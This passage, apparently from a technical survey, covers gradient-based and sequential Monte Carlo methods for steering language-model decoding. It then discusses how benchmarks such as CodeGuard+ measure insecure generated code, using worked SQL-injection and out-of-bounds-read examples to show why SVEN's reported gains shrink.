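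Repeating the step without noise would bring the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where the gradient is zero. The constraint is therefore best satisfied when the probabilities at the position match the base model's whole distribution, and a single word is chosen only in the conversion at the end. In a longer passage, the gradient also includes the effect of each position on the base model's predictions for later ones.

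### Constraints on later text and on wording

Fluency alone moves the gap away from `spider`. The future-token constraint counteracts this by rewarding a soft sequence that makes the fixed text on its right more probable. For right-hand text $x_r$ with $K$ tokens,

$$f_{\text{pred}}(\tilde{y}; x_r) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln P(x_{r,k} \mid \tilde{y}, x_{r,<k})$$

The base model takes the soft sequence followed by the fixed words as input. If raising the probability of `spider` in the gap makes "has eight legs" more probable, the gradient raises the logit of `spider`. The weights on the two constraints determine which has more influence.

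The third constraint, n-gram similarity, rewards overlap with a reference $y_*$:

$$f_{\text{sim}}(\tilde{y}; y_*) = \text{ngram-match}(\tilde{y}, y_*)$$

The matching function is a differentiable approximation to BLEU, a common measure of how many n-grams two texts share. It rewards texts that contain chosen keywords when the n-grams are single words and the reference is a list of those keywords. It can also keep the wording close to a reference sentence by matching longer n-grams.

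Qin and colleagues also use the fluency formula with the right-to-left model. Every constraint must be differentiable, so unit tests and ordinary vulnerability scanners can't be used directly as energy terms for code.

### Writing the missing middle of a story

In the first experiment, on abductive reasoning, the system received the first and last sentences of a story and had to write the one between them. The weights were 0.3 for fluency after the first sentence, 0.2 for fluency read backwards from the last, 0.48 for predicting the last sentence and 0.02 for using keywords found only in the last. Qin and colleagues ran 2,000 steps to produce ten tokens, which GPT-2 XL then completed. From 16 samples per story, they took the five that gave the whole story the lowest perplexity, then kept the one with the lowest perplexity for the middle and ending together.

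Crowd workers rated 200 stories on a scale from 1 to 5 to compare COLD with two other methods. One was DeLorean, an earlier gradient-based method that alternates forward and backward passes. The other was GPT-2 XL, which continued the first sentence without access to the last. COLD had the best overall coherence, while DeLorean scored well only on fit with the first sentence. GPT-2 XL had the best grammar.

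In one story, Arnold is scared of cats at the start and dumps his girlfriend at the end. Both alternatives wrote that he was afraid of the dark. COLD wrote "He had girlfriend who was a cat lover", which explains the ending but lacks an article before "girlfriend". The keyword rule may have caused the error, because it let COLD choose "girlfriend" even where the word was not among the base model's top two tokens.

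Qin and colleagues then removed one constraint at a time and had people rate 125 stories:

| Version | Grammar | Fit with first sentence | Fit with last sentence | Overall coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All constraints | 4.17 | 3.96 | 2.88 | 2.83 |
| Without n-gram similarity | 4.54 | 3.82 | 2.73 | 2.69 |
| Without right-to-left fluency | 4.35 | 3.97 | 2.84 | 2.80 |
| Without future-token prediction | 4.61 | 4.07 | 2.75 | 2.77 |

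Removing each constraint improved grammar but reduced overall coherence, so the constraints do compete. The similarity constraint mattered most. Its weight was only 0.02, but the functions have different scales, so their weights are not directly comparable. Removing future-token prediction, the constraint designed for later text, lowered overall coherence by only 0.06 points.

A separate test of k suggests how uncertain these differences are. At k = 2, apparently with the same settings as the full version above, COLD scored 2.92 for overall coherence. This differs from the full version's score by 0.09, more than the effect of removing either future-token prediction or right-to-left fluency. Qin and colleagues reported no error bars, citing limited computing resources. The effect of k on grammar was clearer, with scores falling steadily from 4.38 at k = 2 to 3.80 at k = 100. Fit with the last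 sentence peaked at 3.09 when k was 10.

Neither test varied the number of samples, so it is unclear how much of COLD's advantage comes from the energy function and how much from choosing the best of 16.

### Rewriting an ending with few changes

The second experiment tested counterfactual rewriting, in which an event in a story is changed and the model must write a new ending that fits the change but stays close to the original. To save computation, Qin and colleagues used only the first sentence of each ending. They gave fluency after the new context a weight of 0.64, right-to-left fluency 0.16, and similarity to the original ending, measured by matching runs of two and three words, 0.2. From 32 samples of 20 tokens, they chose the one with the lowest perplexity in the new context.

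BERTScore measures similarity in meaning, and edit overlap compares each method's changes with those in a human-written ending. Human raters scored 200 examples on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Method | Edit overlap | Human rating, few changes | BERTScore | Human rating, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, new context only | 50.56 | 1.21 | 73.83 | 2.30 |
| Mix-and-Match, BERT-Large | 84.79 | not tested | 66.03 | not tested |
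| DeLorean | 52.90 | 1.81 | 73.66 | 1.92 |
| COLD | 56.84 | 1.82 | 73.47 | 2.12 |

Human raters judged that COLD preserved the original story about as well as DeLorean and was more coherent. The automatic coherence score slightly favoured DeLorean, so COLD's advantage here depends on the human ratings. In one example, the original story had Tom winning at football while Peyton never gave up. When the new context made Peyton the winner, COLD wrote that Tom never gave up, while DeLorean called Tom a great quarterback.

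Mix-and-Match, which samples discrete tokens without gradients, often produced endings too close to the original. Qin and colleagues left it out of the human ratings because it did poorly in the automatic evaluation.

### Including a set of keywords

In the third experiment, the system had to write a sentence containing every word in a set from CommonGen, a collection of everyday concepts. Qin and colleagues used both fluency constraints, rewarded overlap with the keywords, and treated the keywords, in arbitrary order, as text that should follow the sentence. They mainly compared COLD with *NeuroLogic Decoding* (2020), a search method designed for required words, and also with TSMH, a search method that uses random sampling. People rated the sentences' fluency from 1 to 3.

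| Method | Keywords included, % | Keywords included, average | Human fluency | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 94.50 | 4.24 | 2.07 | 54.98 |
| NeuroLogic | 91.00 | 3.30 | 2.53 | 28.61 |
| TSMH | 71.27 | 2.72 | 1.72 | 1545.15 |

COLD's coverage was 3.5 percentage points higher than NeuroLogic's, but its perplexity was almost twice as high and raters found its text less fluent. Given the words "hand", "sink", "soap" and "wash", it produced "The sink soap is a hand wash soap made from natural ingredients", which contains all four words but makes little sense.

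The two coverage columns for NeuroLogic are inconsistent. Each keyword set contains four or five words, so 91% coverage should mean an average of at least 3.64 words, not 3.30. The TSMH row has a smaller mismatch. NeuroLogic's own tests counted inflected forms such as "wrote" for "write", whereas Qin and colleagues required the exact word. Mixing the two counting rules could explain the mismatch, but Qin and colleagues do not mention doing so. With an average of 4.5 keywords per set, 3.30 words would be 73% coverage, and COLD's lead would be about 21 points.

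*BOLT* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) reran COLD as a baseline for its own method, which learns adjustments to the base model's logits but still generates from left to right. COLD reached 94.7% coverage on CommonGen, close to the original figure. Its low perplexity of 18.55 does not indicate better prose, because repetition lowers perplexity and COLD scored 0.214 for repeated three-token sequences, compared with 0.000 for BOLT.

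The developers of BOLT, a competing method, also tested COLD on the attributes that DExperts and Air-Decoding control. An independent classifier found the requested sentiment in 55.10% of COLD's texts, barely above chance, and in 80.12% of BOLT's. COLD lowered the measured probability of a toxic continuation from 0.307 to 0.239, while BOLT lowered it to 0.111. Although these figures come from a competitor, they give little reason to expect an attribute classifier in the energy to control text strongly.

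### Time, length and access

Each update runs the models forwards and then backwards to compute gradients, which requires access to their weights. In a timing test on the rewriting task, COLD took 33.6 seconds per sample with GPT-2 XL and 22.7 seconds with GPT-2 Medium, on one GPU with a batch size of 32. If 33.6 seconds is already an average over the batch, the 32 samples for one rewritten sentence take about 18 minutes. In the BOLT tests, Liu and colleagues measured 2.04 tokens per second for COLD and 13.79 for BOLT.

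The user also has to fix the number of tokens in advance. The base model can extend the text, but it does so by greedy decoding, without using the energy. Longer soft sequences need much more memory because they store a logit for every vocabulary token at every position. When Kumar and colleagues tried vocabulary-sized vectors in their own method, MuCoLa, they ran out of memory beyond 20 tokens even on their largest GPU. MuCoLa therefore updates embeddings instead.

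Researchers disagree about the value of soft sequences. Qin and colleagues say they help COLD explore more widely than Mix-and-Match. Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, argue that continuous sampling makes small, slow changes and balances fluency and control poorly. Their method uses gradients to propose actual tokens at every position, then regenerates the text from left to right with a bias towards those tokens. They report better control than earlier methods, comparable or better fluency, and decoding twice as fast. Mix-and-Match changes one token at a time without gradients, so both findings are consistent with gradients being helpful and soft sequences being unnecessary.

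Kathuria and Kumar (2026) also work with discrete tokens in *Leveraging Pretrained Language Models as Energy Functions for Glauber Dynamics Text Diffusion*. They use a pretrained language model as the energy function in a diffusion model, which generates text by repeatedly refining it, and report results competitive with left-to-right models of comparable size.

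## Why per-token reweighting and gradient sampling miss their target

COLD's energy function scores a whole text, whereas DExperts rescales probabilities at every token. Even with the same scores, the two procedures produce texts in different proportions. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) call the resulting distributions the global and the local product of experts in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. Users usually want the global product, because it keeps the base model's relative preferences among texts with equal scores. Per-token methods do not sample from it in general, and neither do COLD and its close relatives, though for other reasons.

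### Rescaling once per text or once per token

Let $p(x)$ be the base model's probability of a text and $\phi(x) \ge 0$ its score, or potential, which is also defined for unfinished texts. The global product is

$$g(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\phi(x)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $p\,\phi$ over all complete texts. The local product instead chooses each token with probability

$$\ell(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{L(x_{<t})} \cdot \frac{\phi(x_{1:t})}{\phi(x_{<t})}$$

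where $L(x_{<t})$ makes the candidates' probabilities sum to 1. When these factors are multiplied along a text, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the empty text has a potential of 1, what remains is

$$\ell(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\phi(x)}{\prod_t L(x_{<t})}$$

$Z$ is the same for every text, but the product of the $L$ values varies from text to text. A high $L$ means that the text so far has promising continuations, and the local rule removes that advantage by dividing by $L$.

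Suppose a program can start a database query in two ways, A and B, each with probability 0.5. A safe ending follows A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. Safe endings get a weight of 9, unsafe ones a weight of 1, and the openings have no weight of their own.

| Text | Base probability | Weight | Product | Per-token result | Whole-text result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe | 0.05 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.250 | 0.09 |
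| A, unsafe | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.250 | 0.09 |
| B, safe | 0.45 | 9 | 4.05 | 0.494 | 0.81 |
| B, unsafe | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

The per-token rule leaves the probability of opening A at 0.5, because nothing distinguishes the openings at the first token. Whole-text weighting lowers it to 0.18. Safe endings make up 74% of texts under the per-token rule and 90% under whole-text weighting. Both rules give the same ending probabilities once the opening is fixed, so the whole difference comes from the first token.

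### How well experts anticipate the ending

The per-token rule would be exact if each opening's potential equalled the average weight of the texts that start with it. This average is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 for A and 8.2 for B, which gives A its correct share of 1.8/10 = 0.18. Loula and colleagues call this average the expected future potential and note that it is usually intractable to compute exactly because it depends on every possible continuation.

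A trained expert learns from complete texts, so its first-token probabilities already provide an estimate of which openings tend to end well. In the example, a perfect expert trained only on safe texts would give A a probability of 0.1, and a perfect anti-expert trained only on unsafe ones would give it 0.9. DExperts at α = 1 would then overcorrect, writing A just 1.2% of the time, although A begins 10% of the base model's safe texts.

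The per-token formula is exact when α = 1, the anti-expert is identical to the base model, and the expert has learned the whole-text distribution. It then returns the expert's probabilities, so A gets 18%. At α = 2 the formula is no longer exact. Safe endings have a weight of 81, which gives A 11.0% under whole-text weighting but 4.6% under the per-token formula. The main DExperts experiments used α = 2 and α = 3.2, so even with perfect experts they would not have sampled exactly from the whole-text product.

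FUDGE's classifier addresses the problem more directly because it predicts whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. In the example, a perfect classifier would give A 0.1 and B 0.9, which are exactly the right values for someone who wants only safe texts. A real classifier has to estimate these values, often from a few words that give little indication of how the text will end.

### The gap between soft sequences and text

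COLD scores whole texts, so it avoids the problem of local normalisation. Qin and colleagues state that Langevin dynamics converges to the energy's distribution as the number of steps grows and the noise shrinks. But that distribution is over soft sequences, nearly all of which lie between real texts.

In *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023), the preprint of their 2024 paper, Du, Amini and colleagues explain why sampling text in a continuous space can miss the intended distribution. The distribution over texts divides $e^{-E}$ by a sum over real texts, while the continuous one divides it by an integral that also covers the points between them. Two texts with equal energy should be equally likely, but if one lies in a wide valley of the energy landscape and the other in a narrow one, a continuous sampler spends more time in the wide valley. If the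 integral is infinite, there is no valid distribution to sample from, and the sampler can drift away without limit.

Stopping after a finite number of steps adds another error. The convergence result that Qin and colleagues cite also requires the step size to shrink, but they report a single step size, 0.1, for their 2,000-step runs. Du and colleagues analysed a related sampler that moves between real tokens. For one family of simple energy functions, they proved that its error vanishes as the step size approaches zero, but that the number of steps it needs grows exponentially.

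The final top-k filter changes the distribution again, because a text cannot appear if any of its tokens falls outside the base model's top k. In the earlier example "The ___ has eight legs", `spider` accounted for 94% of the target distribution but was only the third most probable word after "The". With k = 2, COLD could not write `spider` unless the user had listed it as a keyword. The filter makes the text more fluent but rules out some of the solutions that the energy is meant to find.

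### MuCoLa: embeddings and thresholds

Because MuCoLa updates token embeddings instead of vocabulary-sized vectors, it stores 1,280 numbers per position for GPT-2 Large, not 50,257, and Kumar and colleagues could generate sequences of up to 500 tokens. Each update is a Langevin step followed by a projection:

$$\tilde{e}^{(n+1)} = \text{Proj}\big(\tilde{e}^{(n)} - \eta \nabla E(\tilde{e}^{(n)}) + \sqrt{2\eta\beta}\, z^{(n)}\big)$$

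Here $z$ is random noise, β sets its strength, and Proj replaces each vector with the nearest real token embedding. In preliminary tests without the projection, most low-energy solutions were garbled text.

The energy also works differently. COLD gives each constraint a fixed weight, which is hard to tune when the constraints have different scales. In MuCoLa, the user sets a threshold for each constraint, such as a toxicity probability below 0.01. If $f_i$ measures how badly a text violates constraint $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ is the threshold, the energy is

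$$E(y) = -\ln P(y) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(f_i(y) - \epsilon_i\big)$$

The system adjusts each multiplier $\lambda_i$ as it runs. The multiplier rises while the text exceeds a threshold, which penalizes the violation more heavily. Once the text is under the threshold, the multiplier falls towards zero, leaving only the base model's energy. A constraint can also compare two models, for example by requiring a DExperts-style expert to give the whole text a higher probability than the anti-expert does.

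On the 10,000 prompts from the DExperts detoxification test, MuCoLa had a toxicity probability of 0.088 and a perplexity of 29.92, compared with 0.118 and 38.20 for DExperts with small experts. The toxicity comparison is slightly doubtful because the DExperts figures match those published a year earlier, and Perspective API may have changed in between. Human raters found the two methods equally good on toxicity and fluency, and MuCoLa more topical. On the CommonGen keyword task, MuCoLa covered 99.7% of the keywords at a perplexity of 23.50, compared with 94.5% and 54.98 for COLD.

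MuCoLa ran for up to 250 iterations and took 15 to 20 times as long as left-to-right decoding. The user has to set the output length in advance, and any classifier used as a constraint must share the base model's embedding table. The multipliers also cannot satisfy incompatible constraints. When Kumar and colleagues asked for a positive text containing a typically negative word, or the reverse, MuCoLa failed about 90% of the time. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) later applied the method to code.

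### Do the samplers draw from their stated distribution?

Kumar and colleagues argue that a text that meets every threshold is a true sample from the language model. Du and colleagues tested such claims on a toy language with two tokens, −1 and +1, and an energy that favours identical neighbouring tokens. This language has so few short texts that they could calculate the correct distribution exactly. COLD's distribution was far from the correct one. MuCoLa's came fairly close at some step sizes but never matched it.

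On GPT-2, the researchers compared the energy of each sampler's texts with the average over 2,000 ordinary samples, which follow the model's distribution by construction. MuCoLa's energy fell at first and then settled at the wrong level, because MuCoLa uses only the gradients at real embeddings. Gradients at isolated points do not determine the energy differences between them, so they cannot determine the texts' relative probabilities.

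The standard remedy is a Metropolis–Hastings test. A sampler in state $x$ proposes a new text $x'$ with probability $q(x' \mid x)$ and calculates the ratio

$$r = \frac{\pi(x')}{\pi(x)} \cdot \frac{q(x \mid x')}{q(x' \mid x)}$$

where π is the target distribution. It always accepts the new text if $r$ is at least 1, and otherwise accepts it with probability $r$. The unknown $Z$ cancels out of the ratio. If the proposal is equally likely in both directions, the sampler always accepts a change from `dog` to `spider` in the earlier example and accepts the reverse about 6% of the time. If it rejects a proposal, it keeps the old text. Adding this test to MuCoLa would require an infeasible integral over all the points that project to each embedding. Du and colleagues therefore used gradients to score real tokens directly, with a penalty on large jumps. Their hybrid sampler proposes changes to many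 positions at first and to one position at a time later on.

One experiment tested whether correct sampling produces better text. GPT-2, fine-tuned on restaurant reviews, was asked for 20 sentences of 20 tokens about each of seven types of food. SVS is another earlier gradient-based sampler.

| Method | Followed the food type | Perplexity | Dist-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.12 | 5.10 | 0.40 |
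| FUDGE | 0.30 | 5.59 | 0.39 |
| MuCoLa | 0.58 | 33.09 | 0.26 |
| SVS | 0.92 | 13.9 | 0.22 |
| Corrected sampler | 0.96 | 6.82 | 0.23 |
| Corrected hybrid | 0.99 | 5.17 | 0.20 |

The hybrid almost always followed the instruction and was about as fluent as unsteered GPT-2, although it used a smaller range of words. FUDGE's low score suggests that its classifier anticipated the food type poorly. These results are encouraging but limited evidence for exact sampling, because they cover only 140 short sentences per method in a narrow domain. Du and colleagues point out that an incorrect sampler can still work well if its errors happen to favour good text.

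### Discrete auto-regressive biasing

The discrete alternative to COLD that Pynadath and Zhang developed, called DAB, keeps two sequences of real tokens, a response and a set of "bias tokens" that guide it:

1. The base model writes an ordinary response.
2. A single gradient calculation shows which token changes would satisfy the constraint better. The system uses it to sample one bias token for every position.
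3. The base model writes a new response from left to right. At each position, the system lowers each candidate's logit in proportion to the squared distance between its embedding and that of the bias token, then takes the highest-scoring candidate.
4. The system repeats the second and third steps and finally returns the response that best satisfies the constraint.

DAB's gradient does not have to pass back through the whole generation process, so each round takes less computation. DAB produced 23.2 tokens per second, against 9.5 for BOLT. COLD was not in this timing test, but in the BOLT paper's own tests, BOLT ran nearly seven times as fast as COLD. Together, these results suggest that DAB is around 16 times as fast as COLD, though the set-ups differed.

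| Method | Positive sentiment, Yelp classifier | Sentiment perplexity | Average maximum toxicity | Keyword success, % | Keyword perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 0.515 | 15.9 | 0.266 | 100 | 242.0 |
| MuCoLa | 0.843 | 34.8 | 0.269 | 100 | 475.3 |
| BOLT | 0.747 | 9.9 | 0.264 | 99.1 | 32.0 |
| DAB | 0.894 | 11.8 | 0.211 | 99.0 | 23.4 |

DAB controls sentiment and toxicity best here, and its fluency is close to BOLT's or better. COLD and MuCoLa included every keyword, but often in ungrammatical text. DAB is therefore a better practical choice than COLD on these tasks, but it does not solve the sampling problem. It approximates one of its two distributions with a single uncorrected step, takes the top-scoring token from the other instead of sampling, and keeps only the best response. Pynadath and Zhang had not yet tested it with several constraints at once.

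### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) returns to left-to-right generation but corrects its bias by running several partial texts, called particles, side by side. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed it for steering language models, at a cost they describe as similar to that of beam search, which also keeps several candidate texts. Loula and colleagues separate the potentials into cheap ones ($\phi_{\text{eff}}$), which can check every candidate token, and expensive ones ($\phi_{\text{exp}}$), such as running the code. They then repeat three steps:

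1. **Extend.** Each particle gains a token from the local product, which uses only the cheap potentials.
2. **Reweight.** The system multiplies the particle's weight by the factor that the local rule divided out, and by the change in the expensive potential:

$$w \leftarrow w \cdot L_{\text{eff}}(x_{<t}) \cdot \frac{\phi_{\text{exp}}(x_{1:t})}{\phi_{\text{exp}}(x_{<t})}$$

3. **Resample.** The system draws a new set of particles in proportion to their weights, so promising texts are copied and poor ones tend to disappear. The new particles all have equal weight.

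With ten particles in the database example, five might start with A and five with B. At the second token, each A particle gets a weight of 1.8 and each B particle gets 8.2. The A particles then have 9 of the total weight of 50, which is the correct 18%.

Resampling too often fills the set with near-identical particles. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) therefore recommends resampling only when the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, drops below a threshold. In the example it is 7.1 out of 10, so a threshold of one third of the particles would not trigger resampling, and the weights alone would make the correction. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) adds a Metropolis–Hastings step after resampling to restore diversity. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies SMC to combinations of several language models, which makes it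 the closest to a DExperts-style product.

Loula and colleagues tested SMC on two coding tasks with Llama 3 models and ten particles. For Python data-science problems from DS-1000, the slow potential ran the partial program on the test case and checked for runtime errors, and all the particles advanced one line at a time. For SQL queries, the fast potential was a grammar, and the slow one checked that each column belonged to a table in the query. The results table gives accuracy in percent, with each particle counted by its weight.

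| Method | Python, 8B model | Python, 70B model | SQL, 1B model | SQL, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.4 | 21.3 | 22.4 | 53.1 |
| Grammar, per token | not used | not used | 25.0 | 55.9 |
| Grammar with corrected weights | not used | not used | 30.1 | 59.7 |
| All potentials, no resampling | 22.5 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 61.8 |
| Full SMC | 28.5 | 40.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 |

The difference between the second and third rows is the most direct measure of how much local normalisation hurts performance. Correcting the weights added 5.1 points for the small SQL model and 3.8 for the larger one. In a third task, specifying goals for a planning system, the same correction made no significant difference. Loula and colleagues conclude that the bias may be less severe in formal languages than in ordinary prose.

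The large Python gains over the base model may partly reflect extra information, because the steered system could run its code on the benchmark's own test case while writing and the base model could not. The version without resampling had the same information, so it is a fairer comparison. Full SMC was about six points better than that version at both model sizes, though the confidence intervals overlap at 70 billion parameters (31–39% and 36–45%). With the 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of particles from 10 to 50 raised accuracy only from 28.5% to 29.2%.

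Loula and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal because the slower checks added an average of only 7 milliseconds per token for Python and 31 for SQL. Those figures leave out the computation needed to generate ten texts instead of one. The 8-billion-parameter model with SMC beat the unsteered 70-billion-parameter model on Python, 28.5% to 21.3%, but ten runs of the small model take roughly as much computation as one run of the large one. The small model still has the advantage of needing far less memory, and its particles can run in parallel.

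For code security, SMC's main attraction over COLD, MuCoLa and DAB is that its potentials need no gradients, so an ordinary vulnerability scanner could supply one. Loula and colleagues did not test this. Their method also assumes that once a text's potential is zero, it stays zero whatever follows. A half-written function may look unsafe until a later line checks the input, so a scanner would have to lower its potential without setting it to zero.

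## How insecure generated code is measured

An experiment on secure code generation needs to identify insecure programs and check that the secure ones still work. Many early experiments did not run both checks on the same programs, which made one well-known defence look much stronger than it was.

### Two kinds of flaw

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue maintained by the non-profit organisation MITRE, gives each type of software weakness a number. CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which a user's input becomes part of a database command. Suppose a web page lets people unsubscribe by entering their email address. A model might write either of these Python lines:

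```python
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM users WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

Both lines work for ordinary addresses. But if a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1`, the first line deletes every user because its condition becomes true for every row. The second line sends the address separately from the command, so the database treats it only as data. The two lines are identical up to `email = `, and the next character determines which one the model writes, so a method that changes next-token scores can act at that point.

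CWE-125, an out-of-bounds read, often results from something the programmer left out. A C function that returns the array element at a user's chosen index should contain a check:

```c
if (i >= 0 && i < size) { return arr[i]; }
return -1;
```

Without the check, the body is just `return arr[i];`, and an index of −5 or 5,000 reads whatever memory lies there. Both versions contain `return arr[i]`, so lowering its probability everywhere would also make the safe version less likely. A per-token method has to make `if` more likely than `return` at the start of the body, because a check after the read would come too late. It then has to get both halves of the condition right.

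### What static analysers catch and miss

A static analyser examines code without running it. For SQL injection, a typical rule traces data from a web request to a database command and warns if the data becomes part of the command's text. Studies in this area usually use CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, because it takes few resources to run and gives repeatable results. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) points out that such tools can miss flaws that depend on an attacker's input or on the context in which the program runs.

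Estimates of CodeQL's accuracy vary widely. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared it with manual inspection on 40 programs, half of which CodeQL had flagged. The two methods agreed on 37. CodeQL raised one false alarm and missed two flawed programs, which gives a recall (the share of flawed programs that the tool finds) of 90.5%. That figure depends on half the sample being flagged. If CodeQL flagged only one program in ten, with the same error rates among flagged and unflagged programs, it would find about half of the flawed ones.

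Other comparisons are less favourable to CodeQL. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) found that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of vulnerabilities, partly because its rules do not cover every CWE. One of the paper's examples is a function that runs a user-supplied shell script without checking it for malicious commands. The task had asked for a function that runs the provided script, so it is debatable whether the function should count as vulnerable. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger gap, reported by the developers of SecurityEval, an early set of security prompts. In code from GitHub Copilot, CodeQL found the weakness being tested in 18.46% of samples, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%.

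*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compared static analysers with exploits, security tests and a language model acting as judge. These other methods classed between 62.0% and 87.3% of working programs as insecure, but the analysers flagged only 4.2–5.6%. Flagged programs were barely more likely to be insecure than programs chosen at random. Analysers probably do better when researchers choose rules for the CWE a prompt is likely to trigger, as in the 40-program comparison, than when a flaw could be anywhere in an application.

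Run-time security tests avoid some of these errors by attacking the program and observing what happens. They include only the attacks the test writers thought of, so a program that passes may have other flaws.

### Four ways to score ten programs

An empty program contains no vulnerabilities. The older security rate, called SVEN-SR after the SVEN model whose developers used it, does not penalise this. It removes duplicate programs and those that do not compile, then divides the number of secure programs left, $s_u$, by the number of programs left, $m_u$. The paper that introduced the CodeGuard+ benchmark, *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, replaced it with measures that include unit tests. If $c$ of $n$ generations pass the unit tests and $s$ pass both the unit tests and the security check, then for one prompt

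$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad \text{secure-pass@1} = \frac{s}{n}, \qquad \text{secure@1}_{\text{pass}} = \frac{s}{c}$$

The second is the chance that a single generation is both correct and secure. The third is the chance that a working program is secure, and it counts as 0 if no program works.

Suppose a model answers the unsubscribe prompt ten times:

| Programs | Number | Works | Secure | Left for the older rate |
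|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies that paste the address into the command | 4 | yes | no | 1 |
| Different programs that send the address separately | 2 | yes | yes | 2 |
| Different programs with only comments or a broken query | 3 | no | yes | 3 |
| Program with a syntax error | 1 | no | not counted | 0 |

The older rate is 5/6, or 83%. Pass@1 is 6/10, or 60%, secure@1 among passing programs is 2/6, or 33%, and secure-pass@1 is 2/10, or 20%. The older rate is higher because it removes duplicates, which hides how often the model generates the insecure version, and because it counts useless programs as successes.

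The general formula for $k$ attempts gives the chance that at least one of them is both correct and secure:

$$\text{secure-pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-s}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

In the example, secure-pass@5 is 78%, but this helps only a user who can tell which of the five programs is secure. Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *CIPHER* that developers generally cannot tell without expert review, which makes the single-attempt figure more relevant to security.

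Dai and colleagues consider secure-pass too strict, because a secure program that fails one unit test may need only a small repair. Their alternative, SAFE, gives partial credit: a secure program that passes a share $q$ of its tests scores $(e^q-1)/(e-1)$, so passing half of them earns 0.38. However, this might reward a program that is secure only because it lacks the code that would have contained the vulnerability.

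### The CodeGuard+ benchmark

CodeGuard+ has 91 prompts in C/C++ and Python, covering 34 CWEs. It adapts them from two earlier collections that had no unit tests, making vague instructions specific, replacing a database that needs a server with one stored in a local file, and updating old libraries. *RESCUE* (2025) describes a version with 94 scenarios.

The unit tests check only whether a program works as intended, so insecure programs can pass. Some tests inspect a database or file after the program runs, some compare printed output with the expected result, and others check only that the program calls a suitable function with the right arguments. To check security, the developers ran two static analysers, CodeQL and Sonar, and counted a program as vulnerable if either flagged it. This reduces missed flaws but allows false alarms from both tools.

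The library updates may also have made some tasks easier. One prompt that originally imported an unsafe function for sending files now imports a safe one. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that models tend to use whatever the prompt provides. On a different benchmark, Python programs mostly reused an unsafe file loader that the prompt had imported. A security score therefore partly depends on how the prompt is written.

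### How the new measure changed the verdict on SVEN

SVEN is CodeGen, a code model with 2.7 billion parameters, plus a prefix trained for secure code. Its developers had reported that the prefix raised the share of secure programs from 59% to 92%. The CodeGuard+ developers tested CodeGen with and without the prefix, using ten generations per prompt for each of ten random seeds. They used nucleus sampling and beam sampling, which keeps several partial programs at once and favours the more probable ones. All figures are percentages.

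| Model and decoding | Older security rate | pass@1 | secure@1 among passing | secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, nucleus | 53.65 | 49.89 | 40.86 | 26.07 |
| SVEN, nucleus | 71.91 | 42.95 | 51.80 | 29.14 |
| CodeGen, beam | 54.08 | 61.35 | 37.26 | 33.77 |
| SVEN, beam | 67.42 | 55.24 | 40.84 | 36.30 |

With nucleus sampling, SVEN's advantage over the unmodified CodeGen model was 18.26 percentage points on the older rate but only 3.07 on secure-pass@1. Switching the unmodified model to beam sampling raised secure-pass@1 by 7.70 points, more than twice as much as adding SVEN's prefix. The 95% confidence intervals for SVEN and CodeGen under nucleus sampling do not overlap, but they reflect variation between random seeds, not between sets of prompts. A difference of 3.07 points equals fewer than three of the 91 prompts.

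With nucleus sampling, the prefix did raise the share of working programs that were secure, from 52% to 68% (secure-pass@1 divided by pass@1). (The table's secure@1 figures are lower because they average over prompts and count a prompt with no working program as 0.) SVEN lost much of this gain because fewer of its programs worked.

Results on individual prompts show how this happened. On a prompt asking for a web page that greets the user, SVEN scored 100% on the older rate and CodeGen scored 22.8%, but SVEN's secure-pass@1 was 4%, compared with 18% for CodeGen. On the unsubscribe prompt, SVEN often wrote incomplete queries, such as `SELECT?`. SVEN was trained on nine CWEs, which 33 of the prompts cover. On 11 of those prompts, its secure-pass@1 was lower than CodeGen's even though its score on the older rate was equal or higher. With beam sampling, SVEN's secure-pass@1 was 51.09% on the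 CWEs it was trained on and 27.88% on the others.

The CodeGuard+ developers were also proposing a competing defence, but later evidence supports their criticism. Dai and colleagues tested SVEN and three other methods, including the CodeGuard+ defence, on two sets of more than 1,000 Python tasks each. Many of the methods did worse than the original model when security and correctness were counted together. Some deleted the vulnerable lines or produced code unrelated to the task. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reran a wider range of techniques and found that the security techniques reduced analyser warnings far more often than they increased the share of working, secure code.

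### How often current models write insecure code

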